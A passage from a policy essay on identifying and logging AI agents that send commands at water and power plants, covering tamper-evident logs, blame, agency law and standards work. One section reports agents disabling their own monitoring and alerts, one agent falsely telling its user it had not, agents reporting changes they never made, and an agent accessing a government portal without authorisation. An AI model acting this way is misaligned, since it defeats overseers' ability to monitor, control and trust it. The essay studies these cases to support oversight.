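
Separate accounts also make it harder for Ana to shift blame. If she typed a dangerous dose under her own login, she couldn't easily blame an agent that always uses a different one. If she and the agent shared a login, her false claim that the agent entered the dose would look the same as an honest colleague's true one.

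Convenience probably explains much of the sharing. Among Baron's respondents, 23 per cent estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days of engineering work, and another 20 per cent said four to ten days, but Ana can lend her login in a minute. A plant that forbids sharing but takes two weeks to issue an agent account should expect people to break the rule.

### Asking the agent what it did

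An investigator could also question the agent, which may explain the change fluently. Incidents in 2026 show why its explanation shouldn't serve as the record.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent migrating a program had removed its monitoring and then told the user that it had not.

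The agents in Joo and Kim's trial made the opposite error by reporting changes they had never made. A plant that relied on such reports could record actions that never happened and miss real ones. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the software that logs its commands.

Giving an agent its own account doesn't help when the agent doesn't log in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, without an account or password, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff noticed the email the following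 afternoon.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have handled its response better. Its records identified the agent, but they helped the agency only after OpenAI searched them and reported the result. A waterworks that buys an agent should therefore have a contract that states how long the provider will keep its logs and how quickly it must report an incident.

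Recent US guidance also emphasises evidence and reporting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitors, retaining evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying government. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

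The three bodies define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action doesn't count if the operator or an attacker directed the agent to take it. To apply that definition to the chlorine dose, an investigator would need to see the agent's instructions as well as its commands.

The OpenAI and Medicare incidents involved software and data, not physical equipment. A comparable incident at an industrial plant is hard to find, and the closest case is a laboratory test. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes in an isolated lab run by the consultancy Booz Allen. The test makes a physical incident easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that one has happened.

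### Logs that reveal tampering

Even a good log is poor evidence if an administrator or intruder can quietly edit it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by hashing each new entry together with the previous hash, just as a console's TPM combines its measurements. A toy version shows how it works. Start with a code of 0. For each entry, multiply the previous code by 7, add the dose in hundredths of a milligram per litre, and keep the last three digits. Suppose somebody later changes the second dose from 2.40 to 2.10:

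| Entry | Original dose (mg/L) | Original code | Altered dose (mg/L) | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 180 | 1.80 | 180 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 500 | 2.10 | 470 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 700 | 2.00 | 490 |

If the forger changes only the dose, the old code of 500 no longer fits the entry. A careful forger would recompute the later codes as well, and the log would look consistent again, so an outside party, such as a regulator or insurer, should hold regular checkpoints. If it received the code 700 before the forgery, the new code of 490 would reveal the change. With this toy rule, the forger could restore 700 by also changing the third dose to 4.10, but real hash functions make this impractical.

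The outside party needs only the hashes, so it doesn't have to see the plant's data. However, an intruder who controls the log can rewrite anything recorded since the last checkpoint without leaving a mismatch. If the plant sends a checkpoint every ten minutes, that can be up to ten minutes of entries.

Checkpoints also can't correct a false entry. In case C, the software would protect the line that attributes the agent's command to Ana. The hashes would show that nobody had edited the line since the last checkpoint, and an inexperienced investigator might mistake this for proof that Ana sent the command.

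The hashes also can't reveal an action that the software never logged. If an agent bypasses the supervisory system and writes directly to the PLC, the chain remains intact. Engineers could program the PLC to count every set-point change it accepts, then compare the count with the log. If the PLC has counted 15 changes and the log lists 14, a change is missing from the log. The software could also add a log entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that a gap shows when somebody has switched logging off.

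### Whether the named person should take the blame

Some people would hold a named person answerable for everything that runs under her authority, because an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. If Ana knows she must answer for the agent, she has a reason to check its permissions before connecting it. A clear rule also stops everyone involved from blaming somebody else.

Organisations rarely follow this rule in practice. When an agent does something unintended, only 6 per cent of Baron's respondents hold the person who started it responsible. Another 28 per cent hold security or IT teams responsible, 25 per cent development or engineering teams, and 18 per cent business or product owners, while 15 per cent are unsure.

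The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns against blaming the nearest person too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technical system instead, because people blame an operator who had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made mistakes partly because the panel misled them, yet they took much of the blame.

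An approval receipt could create the same problem at the waterworks. Ana might approve a dose because the screen showed a false chlorine reading, or because her manager expected her to clear forty requests an hour. If the plant treated her signature as proof that she understood the risk, the receipt would protect the supplier and the managers more than the public.

The named person isn't always innocent, though. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. The driver deserved some blame for her inattention, but Uber had designed a job in which inattention was likely. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received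 three years' probation.

A reasonable rule is to blame people for decisions they could make. Ana deserves little blame for approving a dose if she had false information, no time to check it or no real power to refuse. She deserves more if the plant gave her a separate account for the agent and she lent out her own login anyway. If managers told the staff to share logins because setting up accounts took too long, the managers deserve most of the blame.

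The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and organisations to secure their online services. It doesn't assign legal responsibility, but its advice implies that both the user and the gym could have reduced the risk.

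### Electronic agents in contract and agency law

The word "agent" can mislead here because in law it means a person or organisation that acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under this approach, the program can't be a legal agent, and its user is generally responsible for a malfunction, as with any other tool.

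US contract law uses the term "electronic agent" but gives such agents no legal personality. In the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, the term means a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), an electronic agent's involvement likewise doesn't by itself invalidate a contract, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

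Suppose the waterworks uses an agent to order chlorine and the agent buys ten times too much. The waterworks would probably owe the supplier for the full order, even though nobody there approved it. The act lets some individuals undo a mistake they made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't cover an organisation whose own agent made the mistake.

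Under the same act, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this by showing that a security procedure worked. The official commentary counts the act of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. If Ana may order chlorine for the plant, it therefore hardly matters whether she or the plant's agent placed the order through her account. The important distinction is between the plant's agent and an intruder's, and a password that Ana has shared is poor evidence of which one placed the order.

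These rules cover transactions, so they don't determine who pays if too much chlorine makes people ill. Customers would probably claim that the plant was negligent, for example by letting an agent use an operator's login or by setting no limit on the dose. US employers are also generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so the plant could have to pay even if Ana was at fault. But many waterworks are public bodies, and immunity laws may restrict claims against them.

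Some legal scholars still find agency law useful. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to analyse problems such as an agent having information that the person it serves lacks. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions its users can't interpret. The dosing agent, for example, can't be motivated by a bonus as an employee might be.

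### The supplier's share

Suppliers can argue that the customer chose the agent's task, permissions and login. This argument is strong if the supplier provided separate accounts and told the plant to use them. It is much weaker if the supplier changed the model overnight and the new version chose dangerous doses. The plant would then need to know which version was running at 10:03, but its own log may not show this.

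Contracts often limit what the plant can recover, for example to the fees it paid over the previous year. Such a limit usually doesn't bind a customer who fell ill, because the customer never signed the contract. That customer might sue the supplier over a defective product. US courts are still working out when software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed against its maker, Character Technologies.

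A supplier can also become an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening software had discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday, which sells the software, had acted as the employers' agent. The judge was applying discrimination law at an early stage of the case, so the ruling may not help a water customer, but it shows that a company can't always avoid responsibility by calling itself just a supplier of tools.

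OpenAI's position in the Medicare case was simpler, because it had both built and operated the agent. There was no customer to blame.

### "My agent did it"

Blaming the agent is unlikely to work as a complete defence for the organisation using it. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a court would probably treat a waterworks the same way. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether it caused the harm at all.

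The claim can be much more useful to Ana. An employer that wants to dismiss her, or a prosecutor who has to prove what she knew or intended, needs more than proof that the command came from her account. If she lent her login to the agent, she can admit that and still deny choosing the dose. If a colleague or an intruder started the agent, she may have done nothing worse than leave a session open.

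But she needs evidence, and sharing the login has removed the simplest piece of it. If the AI provider has deleted its logs and the workstation kept no record of its programs, others won't be able to tell her honest denial from a false one.

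## Should agent identification be voluntary or required by law?

A worker blamed for an agent's command would have an easier defence if the plant had given the agent its own account. The main rules for industrial operators in North America and Europe cover accounts, logs and human oversight, but a plant can follow them all and still be unable to tell an agent's command from a person's. NIST and much of the identity industry want to develop voluntary standards. Others want the law to require agent identification, because they think operators who are careless with logins are also likely to ignore voluntary standards.

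### Waiting for the standards

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is still maturing. Thilina and Dissanayaka's draft on consent expired in February, and other drafts still differ on which token field should name the agent. If a law had prescribed one of these designs a year ago, plants might have had to keep it for as long as their PLCs last.

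Legislators would also have to define an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. K-water's dosing models decide and act, but hitting a chlorine target may not count as a complex goal. A narrow definition might exclude those models, while a broad one might include ordinary controllers that have held set points for decades.

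A rule could avoid this problem by requiring a separate account for every program that sends set points, whether or not it uses AI. The plant would then only have to distinguish people from programs.

### Rules that careless operators can skip

The case for requiring agent identification by law is that careless plants may not volunteer. Suppose an agent causes a serious error each year at 1 per cent of 80 careful plants and 10 per cent of 20 careless ones. If only the careful plants adopt identification, it covers 80 per cent of plants but only 0.8 of the 2.8 errors expected each year, or 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever the careless plants stay out, identification covers a smaller share of errors than of plants.

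A water plant's customers can do little about this, because they can't see whether the plant's agents have their own accounts, and they usually can't switch to another supplier.

The North American power industry has had a similar debate about its reliability standards. They were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. The official inquiry found that FirstEnergy, the utility where the blackout began, had violated several of them. The inquiry's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. Congress passed a law to do this in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007.

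Supporters of waiting can cite the same example. The industry spent decades writing and using its standards before anyone enforced them, while most drafts on agent identity are less than two years old.

### NIST's voluntary project

NIST can't make private companies follow its advice on agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The concept paper proposes such a project for agent identity and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

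Booth and colleagues want to explore how access systems can distinguish agents from humans. They ask how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when a human has to approve an action, and how to link the agent's actions to human authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny them. They also ask whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware.

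Most of the listed standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, are familiar. SCIM, which is less familiar, is a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across many systems. A plant that retired its dosing agent could use SCIM to delete the agent's accounts at once on every system that supports the standard.

The paper's three possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, none of which is industrial. The first phase also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, since a company can control its own agents, but an intruder's agent at a waterworks would fall outside both the use cases and the first phase.

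The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November conference talk. NCCoE now offers a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".) The number of responses suggests strong interest, but it doesn't show that the respondents agree.

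NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August, discusses problems raised in the comments, such as shared logins that make it hard for companies to tell an agent from a customer. NIST also warns that an agent that can ask its user for more information might ask for a password. So even if a plant gave its agent a separate account, the agent could still learn Ana's login.

NIST concludes that for consumers, the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". In a comment under the post, Atsign, a company that sells agent identity software, argues that guidance won't fix bad habits, because each of them was the fastest way to get an agent working. It proposes making the safe method the easiest one instead. This is a good argument against relying on advice, or on a law that leaves the safe method slow.

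On 27 October, Booth (2026) published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a broader effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US standards work, lists three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to the blogger shiwani42 (2026) in *Who Is That Agent?*, CAISI planned listening sessions for April on healthcare, finance and education, but again not on water or power.

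Kotz, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, summarises comments to NIST from two industry coalitions that want more than technical standards. They want records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did, so that organisations can assign responsibility after a failure. The coalitions were mainly thinking of agents that buy things, but an investigator at a waterworks would want the same records.

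### Duties that operators already have

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Relevant duties | Does it require telling a person from an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the North American bulk power system | List who may use shared accounts, and log logins | No |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Suppliers and plants, if a contract or regulator requires it | Provide systems that can identify people and, from level 2, software | Only if the agent uses its own identity |
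| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Keep the AI system's logs and assign people to oversee it | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that provide high-impact AI or services using it | Arrange human supervision and keep documents | No |

NERC, which writes reliability standards for the power grid, calls its security rules the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. A utility may keep shared accounts on its more important systems, but it must identify the individuals authorised to use them. It must also log successful logins, failed logins and malicious code, and major control centres must keep these logs for at least 90 days.

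That minimum doesn't include individual commands. If Ana logged in to a grid control system at 08:00 and an agent opened a breaker through her session at 10:03, a log that met the minimum would show only her login. Ninety days may also be too short. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, so if it had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have had one week left to save the relevant ones.

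The CIP standards distinguish people from programs in one place, the definition of interactive remote access, which covers access that a person initiates and excludes communication between systems. Interactive access requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a phone. It is unclear which category applies when Ana logs in to a remote desktop and an agent then operates it. The utility could meet the authentication rule without knowing about the agent.

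IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for industrial security. Part 3-3 comes closest to requiring identification of agents. It defines four security levels, with the fourth intended for the most capable attackers. The requirements cover people and software separately:

- At level 1, the control system must be able to identify and authenticate human users.
- At level 2, it must be able to identify each person uniquely, and to identify software and devices.
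- At level 3, it must also be able to identify each program and device uniquely, and to determine whether a given person took a particular action.
- At level 4, it must be able to determine this for programs and devices too.

An AI agent is software, so a level 4 system should be able to attribute a command to the dosing agent. But part 3-3 covers what the system can do, not how staff use it. Even on a level 4 system, Ana could lend her login to an agent, and the system would attribute the agent's commands to her.

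The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must record events automatically. The organisation using it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system, with the ability to override or stop it. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

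It isn't clear whether a dosing agent would count as a safety component. The act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An AI system that detects overdoses would probably qualify, but one that sets the ordinary dose might not, even though its mistakes could do as much harm.

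If the dosing agent did count, its own log should help an investigator. The log might show that the agent chose 2.4 mg/L at 10:03, and the investigator could match that entry with the supervisory system's log even if the agent had used Ana's account. But the act doesn't require the supervisory system to label the command. The act's separate rule on disclosing AI covers interactions with people, so it doesn't apply to a command sent to a PLC.

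South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, lists energy supply and drinking water production among the areas where AI can be "high-impact". It could therefore affect K-water, depending on whether the dosing models pose a significant enough risk and whether the act covers K-water's own use of them. The act requires human supervision of high-impact AI but does not require a mark on individual commands. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

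### Birth certificates, registries and bills

Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reported that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, suggested in August 2026 that the government may need digital birth certificates for AI agents. The certificate would give each agent an identity, and systems would use that identity to decide what the agent may do. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the government has no unified identity system across its agencies, and that Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the autumn.

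Cossa was talking about government systems and did not propose a duty for private companies. Government purchasing could still spread agent identification, because a supplier that builds agent identities for an intelligence agency can sell the same feature to a water utility.

An agent's birth certificate, like any registry entry, would go out of date if the owner changed the agent's model, instructions or permissions.

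Box Commons, a little-known group, goes further in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It wants NIST to add evidence of safe behaviour to an agent's identity and make that evidence a condition of permission to operate. A plant could then refuse an agent that had a valid key but had failed its safety tests. Somebody would have to design a test that predicts how an agent behaves at a particular plant, which is much harder than checking a key.

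The EU AI Act already includes a registry of high-risk AI systems. Providers will have to register systems for critical infrastructure with national authorities instead of in the main EU database. The entries describe systems, not the copies running at each plant, so a PLC couldn't use the registry to check who sent a command.

Neither of two AI bills introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would make an agent identify itself to the equipment it commands. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them for government testing. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems under federal product liability law. It would also restrict contract terms that protect developers from claims by the companies using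 their systems. This bill could still encourage identification, because a supplier facing a claim would want proof that its agent didn't send the command.

Singapore's guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from January 2026, recommends agent identities that organisations can trace to somebody accountable. Chinese law has required online services to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, with visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the files' metadata. The requirement applies only to content, so it doesn't cover a command such as a message that sets a register to 240.

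### Watching the people behind the agents

A law requiring every agent to be traceable to a person would also create a record of what that person does. At a waterworks, the log could show how often operators ask an agent for help, how quickly they approve its suggestions and when they leave their desks. Schrock proposes measuring approval times to check whether operators read what they sign, but a manager could use the same figures to push them to work faster. If the rule covered agents on the open internet, websites could learn who was behind every search an agent made.

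The US has faced a similar objection over drones, most of which must broadcast an identifier, their position and their operator's position. A drone owner challenged the rule on privacy grounds, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022. The rule allows a temporary identifier that the authorities can link to an owner but bystanders can't.

A plant could use pseudonyms in the same way. Its everyday log would list "operator 17", and an encrypted file would link that number to Ana. To stop a curious manager from opening the file alone, the plant could split the key between the manager and a union representative. As a toy example, suppose the key is 57. The manager receives a random number, 83, and the representative receives 74. Neither can learn anything about the key from their own number, but the two numbers add up to 157, and the last two digits are the key.

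This would work better at a large utility than a small one. If only two operators work at a plant, the shift rota shows which of them is operator 17. The personhood credentials proposed by Adler and colleagues would hide more, but they would also stop the plant from finding out who approved a harmful dose.

### Who issues the identities

Whoever issues compulsory identities can decide which agents may work. A government could refuse an identity to a foreign supplier's agent for political reasons. A cloud company could make identities easier and quicker to get for its own agents than for everybody else's. China introduced a national online ID service for people in 2025. It is officially voluntary but has raised fears that the state could one day cut somebody off from many services at once.

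A single issuer is also an attractive target for attackers. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created hundreds of false ones. Somebody then used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which disrupted Dutch government websites that relied on its genuine certificates. If every waterworks depended on one issuer for agent identities, a similar break-in could force them all to choose between accepting agents with forged identities and rejecting their own agents.

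astral100 (2026), in *Re*, a response to the concept paper, asks NIST to include decentralised identifiers. In some versions of this W3C standard, the owner of an agent creates a key pair, and the identifier comes from the public key. Nobody has to grant the identifier, and no issuer can take it away. The drawback is that it doesn't tell the plant who owns the agent. An intruder can create one as easily as a supplier can.

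It is simpler for a plant to issue identities to its own agents, for example with SPIRE. A law could specify what the plant must be able to show about an agent without naming an issuer. The plant could enrol outside suppliers' agents individually, just as it gives contractors their own passes.

### The cost to small utilities

Suppose a full system of keys, gateways and signed logs costs $60,000 to install and $15,000 a year to run, an average of $21,000 a year over ten years. A town with 1,000 water connections would pay $21 a year per connection, while a city with 200,000 would pay $1.05, even if its system cost ten times as much. These prices are illustrative, but costs like these usually burden small systems most.

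Staff may be an even bigger constraint. A plant with two operators probably has nobody who can renew a certificate at short notice.

This kind of opposition has already helped defeat a rule. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of public water systems. Three states sued, and two water associations joined them. They argued that the agency had skipped the proper procedure and that small systems would struggle with the cost. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

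Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it would apply only to plants that let agents send commands. A small waterworks could avoid the duty by having Ana read the AI's advice and type in the dose herself, which is close to what CISA and its partners recommend. A law could also exempt plants below a certain size. An existing US law, for example, requires water systems to assess their risks only if they serve more than 3,300 people.

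A complete exemption would be a mistake, though. A plant that has the resources to run a dosing agent can probably set up a separate account for it, which may take a few days but needs no new PLC.

### Attackers who ignore the law

Critics are right that a law requiring agents to identify themselves wouldn't stop someone from using an agent to break into a waterworks, because the intruder wouldn't label the agent. A smuggler can likewise switch off a drone's identification broadcast.

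A law could instead require the plant to refuse important commands that arrive without proof. Whether an intruder obeys the law then doesn't matter, because the intruder's agent needs a key that the plant has enrolled. The plant can block an unidentified command before it reaches the pump, which is a major advantage over the police, since a drone can keep flying without identifying itself.

The intruder's agent could still use Ana's login, so for dangerous commands the law would also have to require her approval on a separate trusted display.

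### A duty only for the most dangerous commands

If the law required operators to approve every command, they would soon do so from habit. NIST compares this to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop.

A narrower law could cover only commands that might do serious harm, much like the highest class in Morrison's draft. A dosing agent working at K-water's fastest pace sends 10,080 settings a week. If two of them fall outside the plant's pre-approved range, the law would require a person to approve only those two. The law should exempt safety functions, as Morrison's draft does.

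Somebody has to decide which commands are dangerous, and a plant might set a very wide range to avoid approvals. A regulator could approve the range or at least ask the plant to justify it.

The law could also require a result instead of a particular technology. For example, a plant might have to show within a day which person or program sent any command from the past year, and who authorised it. The plant could use OAuth tokens, SPIFFE certificates or a future technology, which would address much of the concern about writing immature standards into law.

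Inspectors could test this by choosing commands at random. If a plant can't trace a share *u* of its commands, the chance that *n* randomly chosen commands all turn out to be traceable is about:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ

A plant that couldn't trace 10 per cent of its commands would have a 35 per cent chance of passing if an inspector checked 10 commands, but only a 4 per cent chance if the inspector checked 30. Checking 30 commands might take a day or two.

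The test would detect missing records well but false ones poorly. In case C, the plant would produce an entry with Ana's name on it, and the inspector would count the command as traced. For at least a few of the 30 commands, the inspector should therefore also request the workstation and firewall records from the same minute and ask the operator whether she remembers typing the number.
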